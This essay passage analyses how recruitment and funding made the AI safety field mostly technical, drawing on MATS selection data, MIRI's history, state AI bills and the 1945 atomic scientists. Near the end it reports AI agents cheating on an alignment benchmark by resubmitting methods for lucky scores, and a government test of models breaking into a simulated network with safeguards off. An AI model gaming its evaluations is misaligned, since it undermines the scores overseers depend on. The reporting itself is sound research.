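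The premise was therefore false in 2013 if it meant that other people were already doing the political work. It could still be true as a prediction that they would start once AI became important enough, and there was some reason to expect this. When the Future of Life Institute offered Musk-funded grants for research on keeping AI beneficial, it received about 300 applications asking for a total of about $100 million (Tegmark 2015, *AI grant results*). That was about ten times the number of people in the field, by the guess of 30. Many people were evidently willing to work on AI if paid. But Tegmark didn't say how many applications were for political or institutional work, and the response is at least as good an argument that money could have hired more technical researchers.

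By 2022 other people were doing policy research, but hardly anyone was doing advocacy. The Centre for the Governance of AI, CSET at Georgetown University and several other institutes were studying AI policy. Only three of the nine groups that McAleese classes as advocacy date from 2022 or before, and in 2025 they had 33 people. Pause AI and ControlAI both began in 2023, and MIRI also turned to policy after 2022. Probably almost nobody was working on AI-enabled power concentration in 2022, given how few people 80,000 Hours could find three years later. AI Now and the Ada Lovelace Institute were working on the power of AI companies, but not with a takeover in mind.

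The position in 2026 is different for the two problems. Political work on misalignment now involves government institutes, several campaigning groups and some interested politicians. About 40 members of the US Congress have publicly discussed artificial general intelligence or loss of control over AI, compared with a handful in early 2023. That is still only about 7 percent of Congress, and the share is similar elsewhere. Someone used an AI model to read the 1,534 written submissions to the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance and found that 108 of them, also 7 percent, raised loss of control or something like it. Some of those came from MIRI and other groups in the AI safety community. So other people are doing political work on misalignment, but there are few of them, and technical people can't assume that they are doing enough.

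Concentrated power gets more attention at the same meetings. In its *Submission to the United Nations Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the human rights group IHRB says the first missing issue is the concentration of power among the few companies that control computing power, data and the largest models. In July 2026, ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, reported that Secretary-General António Guterres had picked out the concentration of AI power as one of the main points of a UN scientific panel's report.

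It is less clear that this attention will lead to anything. Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration but UN's Vision Entrenches It* points out that the same panel wants AI to spread quickly worldwide, which would require heavy investment from private companies and could strengthen the ones that already dominate.

In 2026, a technical researcher can reasonably leave competition policy and surveillance law to others, because a large and fairly well-funded group already works on them. But only a few dozen people work on the parts of power concentration that depend on much more capable AI. Longview is trying to increase that number by paying experts in other subjects to switch. Its 2026 round offered to buy lecturers out of their teaching and to fund postdocs, training and independent study, alongside grants it expected to range from $100,000 to $2 million a year.

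## How recruitment shaped the field's skills

Longview has to pay experts from other subjects to take up power concentration partly because recruiters in AI safety's early years looked for a different kind of person. The skills argument is that people should choose what to work on based on the abilities they already have, but the field's recruitment helped determine which abilities its members have.

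Founders who thought the problem was technical wrote about technical problems, which attracted people who enjoy them. Some of those recruits went on to run the camps, fellowships and hiring rounds that brought in the next people. They decided who counted as talented and which jobs other members admired, and they naturally had people like themselves in mind. If this continued long enough, technical people would fill the field whether or not it most needed technical work, and each of them could truthfully claim to be better at research than at politics.

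### Olympiad medals and a Harry Potter novel

In June 2012, when MIRI was still the Singularity Institute, Muehlhauser explained in *Reaching young math/compsci talent* why it was recruiting in mathematics and computer science. Friendly AI would need new mathematics, so the institute needed people who could invent it. He wanted young recruits because they are more open to radical ideas, haven't settled into careers and, he thought, are better at inventing mathematics. The last reason was shaky, as one commenter cited a 1988 review that put mathematicians' peak output at around 30 but also recalled once citing studies that put scientists' peak in middle age.

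Muehlhauser described the ideal recruits in *Building toward a Friendly AI team*, written the same month. These "superhero mathematicians" would be about as good at mathematics as medallists at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and also trustworthy, altruistic, hard-working, unusually rational and deeply committed to reducing AI risk. He suspected that almost nobody had all these qualities, so the institute would have to create such people. Because mathematical ability seemed the hardest quality to change, the institute would find people who already had it, teach them about AI risk and rationality, and give three-month trials to the best of those who became committed.

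Someone who understood governments and already worried about AI, but was ordinary at mathematics, would have failed at the first step. Requiring mathematical talent was reasonable for a team whose job was to prove theorems, but it is a much less obvious qualification for the wide range of other purposes Muehlhauser expected these recruits to serve if the team turned out to be a mistake. One commenter also questioned the plan for the team itself, asking why it seemed to include only one philosophical thinker when the mathematicians might not catch that person's mistakes.

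The institute's recruiting methods suited the people it wanted. One was SPARC, a summer programme on rationality for high school students with exceptional mathematical ability, which cost about $30,000 in 2012. It had no classes on existential risk, but it put students in touch with people who worked on it. One of its organizers said that SPARC relied heavily on competition results to choose students, partly because they were a good early sign of ability and partly because the instructors knew the competition world and had credibility there.

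Another tool was *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a novel Yudkowsky was publishing online. Muehlhauser thought a surprisingly large share of people in mathematics and computer science departments read it, and he planned to print the opening chapters cheaply in Taiwan and hand them out at leading departments.

By 2014, MIRI had hired two new researchers through its workshops. It planned to give tutorials in many cities and to keep funding SPARC, whose lead organizer, Paul Christiano, was an olympiad medallist and a frequent guest at the workshops. It was also considering cash prizes and advertisements in magazines for mathematicians and computer scientists. MIRI was open that its first aim was to fill its own jobs, which no one else offered, and its second was to build a wider field. But because it was one of the two main employers in a field of about 30 people, its hiring largely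 determined what the field was good at.

The Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019) records that the fund's managers recommended $28,000 to give copies of the novel to winners of two mathematics olympiads, one of them the European competition for girls. A private donor paid for the books before the Centre for Effective Altruism had decided whether to approve the grant, so the fund never did. A critic saw little reason to think that the novel would interest medallists in the long-term future more than other reading would. One of the managers replied that recruiting medallists into effective altruism shouldn't be the aim.

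The grants that the fund did pay in that round are better evidence of its priorities than the novel is. By a rough sorting, about $255,000 of the $875,150 went to technical alignment research and training, and $70,000 went to two people working on AI strategy. A careers workshop on AI governance received $17,900. The fund's managers agreed with the workshop's organizers that the field was immature and hard to enter.

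However, the loop began before the institute had mathematicians who could recruit others like themselves. One hostile commenter complained in 2012 that none of the institute's core staff had done anything interesting in mathematics. If that was fair, the institute's beliefs about the problem led it to recruit for a skill it lacked.

### From recruit to recruiter

Neel Nanda, who now researches AI safety at Google DeepMind, read Yudkowsky's novel when he was 14. It led him to effective altruism, and at 17 or 18 he went to a summer camp on rationality. At Cambridge he joined the effective altruism group, and a call with 80,000 Hours persuaded him to be less of a perfectionist about careers in AI safety. He nearly took a job in finance, but did three AI safety internships and then joined Anthropic. He now chooses fellows through a process that runs in parallel with the main one at MATS. This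 research fellowship places about 120 people with about 100 mentors each round.

Ryan Kidd read the same novel in high school. He was doing a doctorate in physics when he took part in the pilot of MATS, and he sent one of its organizers a document on how to improve it. He has helped lead the programme since late 2022.

*The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (Asya Bergal, 2026) includes both stories. Bergal works at Coefficient Giving, which has funded many of the programmes in them, and she says she picked her examples partly because she admires these people's work. Her other examples include a governance grantmaker who came through the effective altruism group at Oxford and a video presenter with acting experience. So the same groups and workshops could bring in people for non-technical work once there was work for them to do.

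In *How did the AI Safety talent pipeline come to work so well?*, Acelas (2025) divides the field's history into three stages. Before 2016, books and essays made the case for AI safety. From about 2016 to 2021, the writers and their keenest supporters started organizations and learned to run programmes. When AI became famous in 2022, they were ready to take in large numbers of newcomers. If this is right, people who were persuaded by technical arguments before 2016 had a lot of influence over whom the field admitted after 2022. This history may also explain why so few people worked on AI-enabled power concentration in 2025, since the detailed case for working on it was new and hardly anyone had had time to gain experience.

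### How long would the first mix of skills last?

A simple model with invented numbers shows how much depends on the newcomers. Suppose 90 percent of a field's founders are technical, the field needs 50 percent, and it grows by 25 percent a year with nobody leaving. If s is the technical share of its members and r is the technical share of the newcomers, then

next year's share = (s + 0.25r) / 1.25

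| Newcomers' mix of skills | Technical share after 3 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the members' | 90 percent | 90 percent |
| Halfway between the members' and what the field needs | 79 percent | 64 percent |
| Exactly what the field needs | 70 percent | 54 percent |

If newcomers mirror the members, the technical share stays at 90 percent however fast the field grows. If they fall halfway between the members and the needs, the gap shrinks by a tenth each year, from 40 percentage points to 36 after one year and 14 after ten. Faster growth helps in this case, and at 50 percent a year the technical share would fall to about 56 percent in ten years. But even if the field started recruiting perfectly tomorrow, it would have the wrong mix for several years.

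People can also change jobs. Suppose that newcomers split between technical and political work in the same proportions as existing members, but that 5 percent of the technical people move into political work each year. The technical share then falls to 54 percent in ten years, almost exactly as it would with perfect recruitment. However, a large part of the political staff would be people whom the field had chosen for their mathematical skill, and a headcount would not show this.

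The model's weakest assumption is that anyone knows what the field needs.

### Who gets into MATS

The best public data on selection come from MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* (2026), which covers the summer 2026 round. In that round, 2,203 people applied and 126 received offers. Applicants could choose more than one track, so the rows in the table overlap.

| Track | Applicants | Offers | Offers per 100 applicants |
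|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical research | 1,683 | 107 | 6.4 |
| Theory | 687 | 36 | 5.2 |
| Policy and strategy | 445 | 17 | 3.8 |
| Technical governance | 373 | 20 | 5.4 |
| Compute infrastructure | 277 | 6 | 2.2 |

About 20 percent of applicants had chosen policy and strategy, compared with 13 percent of those who received offers. Selection therefore made the group somewhat more technical, but most of the imbalance already existed among applicants, perhaps because people with political skills had decided the programme wasn't for them.

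*Does the policy/governance rubric work?* (MATS, 2026) explains that MATS scores policy applicants on research skills and analytical communication, not programming. Mentors mostly chose strong researchers. In random pairs of one applicant whom mentors wanted and one whom they didn't, the wanted applicant had the higher research score 79 percent of the time and the higher soft-skills score 61 percent of the time. Mentors wanted none of the 91 policy applicants with low research scores. A research fellowship should select for research skill, but this means that a gifted lobbyist who is a poor researcher has to enter the field some other way.

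For the empirical track, research skills count for half of the score, technical execution for 35 percent and soft skills for 15 percent. Mathematics is a fifth of the technical part, or only 7 percent of the total, while machine learning engineering is 17.5 percent of the total. Muehlhauser's plan had started with mathematical ability. Between 2012 and 2026, technical people evidently changed their minds about which technical skills mattered, as it became possible to experiment on AI systems. They corrected their criteria within technical work, but this was presumably easier than learning to recognize a good campaigner.

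Some of the criteria may not measure what they are supposed to. MATS (2026) reports that over three rounds, applicants who did well on a coding test were more likely to get in, but that the scores of those admitted had almost no relation to mentors' later ratings of their work. The test may measure something the programme doesn't need. Alternatively, low scorers may have got in only if they were excellent in other ways, which would hide a real benefit of coding skill among those admitted. MATS recommends giving the test less weight or dropping it.

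MATS also scores applicants' opinions by asking them to rank the risks from AI and comparing their answers with a reference ranking. MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* (2026) finds that mentors wanted 15.1 percent of the applicants whose answers matched it best, and 3.8 percent of those whose answers matched it worst. People who have thought hard about AI may both give the expected answers and be better candidates, so the opinions themselves may have had little effect on mentors' choices. But a filter like this could affect which problems a field works on, regardless of applicants' skills. If the reference ranking put misalignment well above power concentration, for example, a programmer who thought a coup was the more urgent danger would score lower.

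MATS has been broadening. After its winter 2023–24 round, it planned to support mentors in AI governance and to test more applicants on software engineering. It now has a *Strategy and Forecasting* track that covers geopolitics and the future of institutions. For autumn 2026, it added a track for people who want to found organizations or build up the field.

### Too many researchers?

In August 2025, someone who had spent six months applying to fellowships without success argued that AI safety trained far too many researchers and hardly anyone else. This person counted more than 20 full-time fellowships, only three of which were for people who didn't want to do research. A survey of 25 leaders in effective altruism had found that the skills they most wanted to recruit were leadership, policy expertise and media engagement.

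According to this argument, the imbalance sustains itself in several ways. Research fellowships admit fewer than 5 percent of applicants, and those admitted are much more likely to stay in the field. When an organization later needs a manager or an advocate, it finds mostly former researchers, whose best skill is research. Someone at the 94th percentile in research might be at the 99th in advocacy, but would be turned down for a fellowship and never get to show it. Newcomers also see that fellowships bring recognition, so they keep applying for them instead of contacting campaign groups. Employers treat a fellowship as proof of commitment, which favors researchers who want to become managers over managers from outside the field.

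One reader with a lot of hiring experience would have preferred a researcher to a business graduate for a management job. They had taught technical people to be adequate managers, but couldn't teach a business graduate enough about the research to set good priorities. A mathematician who had worked in the civil service agreed, and described teaching mathematics to non-technical people at an effective altruist organization until all of them dropped out. These are good reasons to choose technical people to lead technical teams, but they apply much less to lobbying, where the hard part is knowing how a bill gets through a committee.

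Other employers had the opposite problem. In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, who reported that many technically strong candidates for governance jobs didn't know which government agencies exist or how Congress differs from the executive branch. Much of this knowledge comes only from working in government, so MATS suggested placing trainees in congressional offices and agencies. MATS interviewed fewer people about governance than about technical work, so this finding is less certain than its others.

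Several participants quoted in *AI safety is maturing. Is its generalist talent pipeline?* say that a competent senior professional can learn enough about AI safety for most generalist jobs in weeks, whereas judgement and outside relationships take years to develop. If they are right, it would often be quicker to teach a former official about AI than to teach an AI researcher about government.

The main shortage described in the MATS interviews was of senior researchers who could supervise junior ones. Because supervisors had so little time, organizations hired only people who needed little help. They relied most on their own experience of working with a candidate, or on the word of a colleague who had worked with them. This is a sensible way to avoid hiring mistakes, but it favours people who already know someone in the field, and most people in the field are researchers.

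Different organizations notice different shortages. *AI safety's biggest talent gap isn't researchers*, a post from April 2026, says the field most lacks generalists, such as programme managers, founders and chiefs of staff. The post also announced a training programme for generalists, so its writers had an interest in that conclusion. They estimated that about 20 research fellowships would train 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026, while about seven non-research fellowships would train around 300. They reported that research vacancies attract dozens of qualified applicants, while other vacancies often attract hundreds of applications but five or fewer qualified applicants.

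That last comparison depends on what "qualified" means. The post's requirements include strong commitment to the mission and good knowledge of AI safety, which people usually acquire by spending time in the field. So the shortage comes partly from how people enter the field, not only from a lack of capable people.

Weronika Zurek's *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), which reviews about three years of posts on hiring, shows how easily people in the field can overlook relevant experience outside it. Zurek wrote that, apart from effective altruist organizers, there were almost no pools of candidates outside AI safety with experience of building a field. A commenter found this astounding, since the environmental, labour and civil rights movements have been doing this for decades and the Sierra Club alone has a chapter in every US state. Zurek had already told another commenter that such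 people exist but are hard for an employer to find.

Zurek also thinks AI safety rewards researchers more than the people who lead its organizations, unlike most companies and political parties. By contrast, one reply to the August 2025 argument called strategy and leadership probably the highest-status work in the field, with policy expertise not far behind. Neither had data on status. But few of these complaints are about a lack of politics. Zurek found 15 to 20 governance and policy fellowships, which probably train several hundred people a year, though many of these fellowships also train researchers. The programmes seem to favour research of every kind over campaigning and lobbying. Some unpublished data Zurek had seen suggested a need for experienced political operators, but there was almost no public information about whom governance organizations were trying to hire.

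### Has the pattern weakened?

By McAleese's counts, only about 43 percent of the people the field added between 2022 and 2025 were technical. If newcomers had mirrored the 2022 membership, 75 percent would have been. Even if only 62.5 percent had been, halfway between the 2022 share and an even split, the field would have been about 66 percent technical in 2025, compared with the 55 percent he found. So either the loop had become much weaker by then or the two counts aren't comparable. The second explanation is hard to rule out because of the differences between his lists.

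Both could be partly true. Governments and campaign groups hired mostly outside the fellowships, so the field as a whole could have become more political while the fellowships kept producing researchers.

Governance may also have developed its own loop. Chris Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* uses online profiles to trace 647 people from nine fellowships. Thirteen had moved between MATS and SPAR, another technical programme, and 13 between the fellowship at the Centre for the Governance of AI and a research fellowship called ERA. The governance programmes were about half the size of MATS but exchanged people just as often. These exchanges might produce policy researchers as reliably as SPARC and the workshops produced mathematicians. But only 12 percent of the 647 had done another fellowship beforehand, so most of them came in from outside.

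### Fit, selection and funding

A field can be full of technical people because it needs them, because they choose one another, or because funders pay for them. If need is the explanation, the mix of skills should change when the work changes, and technical tests should predict who does well. The growth in policy work after 2023 and the shift from mathematics to machine learning both fit this explanation. The coding test at MATS did not predict who did well, which counts against it unless the admission process is hiding the test's predictive value.

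If technical people are choosing one another, one would expect the field to stay technical even after its leaders say they want other skills, and employers to turn down capable people who lack the usual background. The hiring complaints of 2025 and 2026 roughly fit this pattern, but they come mostly from people who train or recruit for a living, and the headcounts are evidence against it.

If funders shaped the field's mix of skills, that mix should follow their grants after a delay of a few years. A single funder could have had that much influence. Zurek estimates that Coefficient Giving provides well over half of all charitable money for AI safety. In 2023 the funder surveyed 329 people who worked on global catastrophic risks or seemed likely to, and 60 percent named a programme it was funding among the four biggest influences on their careers. Bergal warns that the sample came partly from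 those programmes and that respondents knew who was running the survey. The survey also can't show that the funder preferred technical people, since the most common answers were university groups and 80,000 Hours, which are open to everyone.

Climate research is a useful comparison because its funders had nothing to do with MIRI or olympiads. Indra Overland and Benjamin Sovacool (2020), in *The misallocation of climate research funding*, found that between 1990 and 2018 the natural and technical sciences received 770 percent more funding for climate research than the social sciences. Only 0.12 percent of all research funding went to social science research on limiting climate change. Overland and Sovacool thought funders assumed that once scientists worked out the causes and remedies, politicians and the public would act.

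This resembles the assumption in AI safety that other people would do the politics, and it suggests that a field can become heavily technical without a small group of founders recruiting people like themselves. But comparing funding exaggerates the imbalance, because satellites and supercomputers cost far more than interviews with voters. Climate change also had large environmental movements and political parties working on it, regardless of what the research councils funded. AI safety had nothing comparable in 2013, so a similar imbalance in its research could have done more damage.

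Funding and selection are also hard to separate in AI safety, because the funders come from the same small field. Zurek cites an estimate of only 30 to 60 AI safety grantmakers in the world. One of them, Max Nadeau, taught at a machine learning bootcamp run by the research group Redwood and then interned there. Someone he met during the internship offered him a job before he graduated, and he now makes grants for technical AI safety at Coefficient Giving.

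## How well technical people do political work, and how automation changes the comparison

The mathematicians and programmers the field recruited can still be useful in political jobs that depend on knowing how AI systems behave. More of their ability may carry over to political work than the skills argument assumes. The argument also treats their relative ability as fixed, so it may become outdated now that AI systems can do some alignment research themselves.

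### Policy jobs that need technical training

Governments need people who can test AI systems. In *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute describes asking three OpenAI models to break into a simulated company network. Two of them got in, although the institute's staff had reviewed the network's security and had not deliberately planted a way in. The testers had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, so the result shows what the models can do, not what a member of the public could get them to do. Building a test like this requires security engineers, who don't need to be charming to do the work.

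Testers also need powers that technical skill doesn't give them. In April 2026 the institute found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could complete a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, which would take an expert about 20 hours. OpenAI still released a version to the public, relying on safeguards to block dangerous uses. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*, the government's evaluators had the expertise to test those safeguards but could not verify the final version. Winning them the right to do so takes ordinary political work.

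Drafting rules about computing power requires technical people. Several laws and bills apply only to models whose training takes more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable value inside the model) per token (a fragment of text it learns from). A model with a trillion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens would therefore take about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, and its developer could get under the limit by using a quarter less text. The developer might also train a smaller model to copy a larger one's answers. The people drafting the rule have to anticipate these workarounds. Enforcing it may require hardware engineers and cryptographers to design chips that can report how their owners use them without revealing trade secrets.

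Advising legislators is closer to ordinary political work. Some policymakers with influence over AI haven't known what "open sourcing" a model means, or how easily a user can remove a model's safeguards by training it a little more. One reportedly began to favour restrictions on releasing some models after learning that this extra training takes a small fraction of the computing power used to build the model. An engineer could explain that in five minutes. But an adviser also has to know which committee is about to decide something, and be there when it does. The hiring managers MATS interviewed found that many technical candidates lacked this kind of knowledge.

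"Political work" is too broad a category for comparing people. In the illustration with ten technical people, each could produce 1 unit of political work a year. More realistically, the same person might produce 3 units a year testing models in a government institute but 0.2 trying to win over a hostile senator.

### MIRI after 2023

MIRI is the closest thing to an experiment in moving a technical organization into politics. It began to scale back alignment research in late 2020 and turned to communications and governance in 2023, after losing hope that the research would succeed in time. The change was slow. When MIRI published an update at the end of 2024, a reader complained that it said little about what the institute had done that year. A member of the communications team replied that much of the year's energy had gone into "revving up", which meant hiring people, moving office and starting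 long projects. MIRI expected to spend $5.6 million in 2024, and it didn't know how many of the funders who had paid for alignment research in 2019 would also pay for the new work.

MIRI's leaders mostly stayed, but some changed roles. *April 2024 Newsletter* (Stewart, 2024) reports that Bourgon moved from chief operating officer to chief executive and Soares from chief executive to president. Below them, MIRI hired Thiergart to manage research and Gretta Duleba to manage communications. In 2024 it parted ways with its agent foundations team, whose mathematical work was closest to its old programme. The communications team was growing, and Stewart had recently joined it.

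When MIRI announced the new strategy, a commenter who welcomed it wondered whether staff recruited for technical knowledge and optimism about solving alignment could switch to work that needs quite different skills. MIRI mostly didn't ask them to, so its experience is poor evidence about whether mathematicians can learn politics. It is fairly good evidence that a technical organization can hire people who already know how to communicate.

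In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that governments must stop anyone from building superintelligent AI. MIRI (2025) described the book as its communications team's main recent focus. According to 4o4 AI's *MIRI Newsletter 125*, it reached the *New York Times* bestseller list and appeared in Spanish, Italian, Bulgarian and other languages. Reviewers disagreed about its quality. Clara Collier, in *Asterisk*, thought it more accessible than its authors' earlier writing but less coherent.

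In the discussion of MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, someone from the institute suggested that people could judge "at least a little bit" from the book whether MIRI can succeed at unfamiliar work. That seems about right. Writing a bestseller was new for MIRI, but Yudkowsky had been writing for a general audience since before the institute chose mathematics in 2013, and his fiction had drawn many of the field's recruits. The book suggests that MIRI had underused one of his skills, not that people who are good at theorems are usually good at publicity. A bestseller also can't show by itself that any government has changed its position.

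The other team works on technical governance, meaning how a government could carry out and check the policies MIRI wants. MIRI's *Announcing* (2026) lists six papers that the team was about to present at a workshop of a leading machine learning conference. This is political work that suits the old kind of recruit. But MIRI also produces work that needs no mathematics, such as a memo, updated in October 2026, that collects statements by Chinese officials in favour of international cooperation on AI. Soares now speaks at meetings of chief executives. He wanted to reform governments as a teenager, so perhaps it's not surprising that he was one of the people who could make the move.

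One critic of the new strategy predicted that MIRI would gain little political influence but would discourage people from doing technical research. The prediction about research looks wrong so far. By McAleese's counts, the technical side of the field doubled between 2022 and 2025, so if MIRI put some researchers off, others more than replaced them. The prediction about political influence is much harder to judge. MIRI wants an international halt, which hasn't happened, but it never expected success to be likely.

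### Three state bills

Campaigns for particular laws are easier to assess. The Center for AI Safety, whose director Dan Hendrycks has a doctorate in machine learning, set up a lobbying arm that co-sponsored California's SB 1047 in 2024. The bill covered models that cost over $100 million and took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. Their developers would have had to write safety plans and be able to shut the models down, and the state could have sued them over catastrophic harm. Both houses passed the bill by large majorities, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, objecting that it applied only to the largest models, and applied to them whether or not they were used in risky settings.

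Technical people did not do this alone. Scott Wiener, the state senator who introduced the bill, is a lawyer, and he had published an outline of a similar bill in 2023. The other two co-sponsors, Encode and Economic Security California Action, were campaign groups. Wiener would probably still have introduced a bill without the Center for AI Safety, though perhaps one with less about catastrophes. The veto is also weak evidence that technical people handled the politics badly, because large technology companies and several of California's members of Congress opposed the bill, and better lobbyists might have lost too.

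When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he asked a group of academics to recommend a different approach. They favoured transparency, and in September 2025 he signed SB 53, another of Wiener's bills. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. SB 1047 may therefore have done some good by failing, since Newsom might not have asked for recommendations if it had never reached his desk. But the leading companies had already promised at an international summit in May 2024 to publish safety plans, so SB 53 partly holds them to that promise. The law may add little to what they would have done voluntarily until one of them wants to stop.

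New York's RAISE Act is the best example of a technical person doing political work well. Alex Bores, the assembly member who wrote it with state senator Andrew Gounardes, has a master's degree in computer science and worked as a data scientist. The legislature passed the act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law. It's unclear what New York would have passed, if anything, without California's law. But Bores didn't come from the AI safety field, and he had already spent years becoming a politician, which a researcher can't do in a month.

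The campaign groups contributed most at the start, by getting detailed bills written, but the outcomes depended on two governors. This could mean that technical people are good at the content of a law and weak at the politics around it, or only that governors make the final decision.

### Alarm before coalition

A federal vote in July 2025 went much better for people who wanted AI laws. Republicans in Congress had tried to impose a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the measure. AI safety groups had campaigned against it, but so had state governments, child-safety campaigners and people worried about musicians' rights. The measure would probably have failed without the AI safety groups, but it would have been much less likely to fail without the other opponents.

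In April 2026, Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argued that a technical community focused on extinction had sounded the alarm before building a broad coalition that could turn people's anger into political action. A protest in San Francisco that March against the race to build AI had drawn between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, mostly men. A few weeks later, somebody threw a petrol bomb at the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. The man police arrested had written online about the existential risk from AI, and many strangers on social media cheered him on. The article called this perhaps "a foreseeable consequence" of raising the alarm before building a coalition.

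One attack is not much evidence that warnings about AI radicalize people. The article itself points out that decades of warnings about climate change haven't led to the violence against oil executives that one might expect if such warnings reliably radicalized people. Two other people arrested for shooting at Altman's house in the same week reportedly had no connection with the first man.

The charge of insularity is better supported. About two years earlier, a survey asked 17 prominent people in AI safety what mistakes the community was making, and they complained most about overly theoretical arguments and insularity. Alex McCoy, who builds alliances with left-wing groups for the campaign organization Humans First, told Transformer that AI safety will never have as much money as the industry, so it has to join forces with people who are already worried about jobs, surveillance, children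 or data centres. He thought these worries all stemmed from a few unaccountable investors and executives seeking enormous power. If he is right, power concentration is the easier problem to build a coalition around, and a movement that wanted mass support should have started with it.

Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, disagreed. He thought a movement that took up everyone's complaints would end up dropping the issue of extinction, and that popular policies are often bad. In his view, the community's best assets are its expert credibility and the public's vague support for regulation, and a badly run popular movement could ruin both. His argument is close to the older one that amateur politics backfires, but he recommends a different kind of politics rather than a return to mathematics.

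The article also includes a case that doesn't fit the idea that communicators are safer than mathematicians. John Sherman had worked in television and video for decades before he took up AI risk. The Center for AI Safety hired him to lead its public engagement, then parted with him a little over two weeks later, after clips emerged of him saying that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the companies' buildings. He said he regretted the wording. His experience with general audiences didn't prevent the kind of mistake that people fear from amateurs.

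The AI industry was spending heavily on the 2026 elections. Leading the Future, a network of political committees backed by investors and AI executives, had reported raising more than $75 million by April and claimed $140 million. Its first target was Bores, when he ran for Congress. Two former members of Congress, one from each party, set up Public First, the main network on the other side, and the AI company Anthropic gave it $20 million. So when money became available, the people who wanted regulation hired politicians. A crowded primary in one Manhattan district can't show much about either side's skill, but the industry evidently thought Bores was worth stopping because he had written a state safety law.

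### The physicists in Washington

Scientists with no political experience have occasionally done much better than this. In October 1945, two months after the bombing of Hiroshima, the US War Department backed a bill that would have let serving officers run the nuclear programme and severely punished breaches of secrecy. Scientists from the wartime bomb project took leave from their laboratories and went to Washington to oppose it. They formed a federation, briefed journalists and explained nuclear physics to congressmen. In August 1946 President Truman signed a different bill, sponsored by Senator Brien McMahon, which put the programme under a civilian commission.

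They had a lot of help. Edward Levi, a law professor at Chicago, went through the first bill for them. James Newman, a lawyer in the administration, helped to draft McMahon's bill, and the physicist Edward Condon advised the senator's committee. A separate body brought in trade unions, churches and teachers' groups. This closely matches the division of labour that the skills argument recommends, except that the scientists went to Washington themselves and started the campaign.

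Officials in Truman's administration also disliked the first bill, and McMahon stood to gain from making atomic energy his subject. The scientists may have tipped a decision that was already close. They also got less than they wanted. After news broke in February 1946 of a Soviet spy ring in Canada, Congress gave the armed forces a formal role alongside the commission and kept strict secrecy rules. Negotiations over the scientists' larger aim, international control of nuclear weapons, had stalled by the end of the year.

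The atomic scientists partly won the argument over who should control a powerful technology within one country, which for AI is a question about concentrated power, and lost on a worldwide agreement like the one MIRI wants. But they had advantages that AI researchers lacked in 2013. Everyone had seen what the bomb could do, physicists were among the most admired people in the country, and no nuclear industry was spending millions to defeat them. AI researchers in 2026 have some of the same public awareness of what their technology can do, and a little of the physicists' prestige. Many of the physicists went back to their laboratories within a year or two, so their comparative advantage in physics was not a reason to stay out of politics in the months when political work mattered most.

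### Alignment research at four dollars an hour

If technical people's political skill has changed slowly, the price of technical research has not. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave AI agents ten known faults to fix in small open models. The faults included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) and compliance with harmful requests that someone has disguised. Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each would read the literature, propose a training method, spend about half an hour of computer time training the model, and see how well it scored on three to five tests. They could read one another's results. For each test the score was

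share of the gap closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares. A method that closed 80 percent of the gap on one test and 20 percent on another would get 40 percent, and a method that achieved nothing on one test would get zero whatever it did on the others. This made it hard to succeed by exploiting a single test.

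For all ten faults, the top method also improved the model's results on a test the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large.

For comparison, 28 people with an average of two and a half years in AI safety each spent up to eight hours developing ideas for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. An agent cost about $4 an hour, not counting the computers that trained the models, while the researchers were paid $150 an hour. Five agents working for 6.4 hours would cost about $130, while the four or so human ideas for each fault would cost up to about $5,000.

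The contest favored the agents, which could see their scores and try again, while each person submitted one untested idea. On three of the seven faults, no human idea scored above zero without damaging the model's general abilities, and a researcher who had found this out would presumably have changed the method. The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 attempts, so it includes some luck. Chen and colleagues treat the result as a reason to divide the work rather than as a direct comparison. People would choose or build the tests, agents would find promising methods, and people would refine those methods.

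Another of their results is harder to explain away. The agents did about as well in 30 runs where they chose their own direction as in 30 that started from a human researcher's idea. So when a good test exists, an experienced researcher's advice about where to start seems to help little.

In a separate trial, agents running on Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of a slightly more capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. With that data, the early version scored 65 percent on an alignment audit, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released after full training. But the audit covered only the ten faults, and someone had to know about those faults and build the audit before the agents had a score to improve. The agents also needed watching, since 39 of the 1,601 attempts in the main study involved cheating, mostly by resubmitting the same method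 in the hope of getting a higher score by chance.

### Who can judge the research?

Much alignment research has no score to improve. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2026) worry that AI agents doing this kind of work could make systematic errors that neither the agents nor the people checking them notice, even if the agents aren't trying to deceive anyone. A company might then be confident that an unsafe system was safe. If so, people who can tell good safety research from bad would become more valuable as agents produce more of it.

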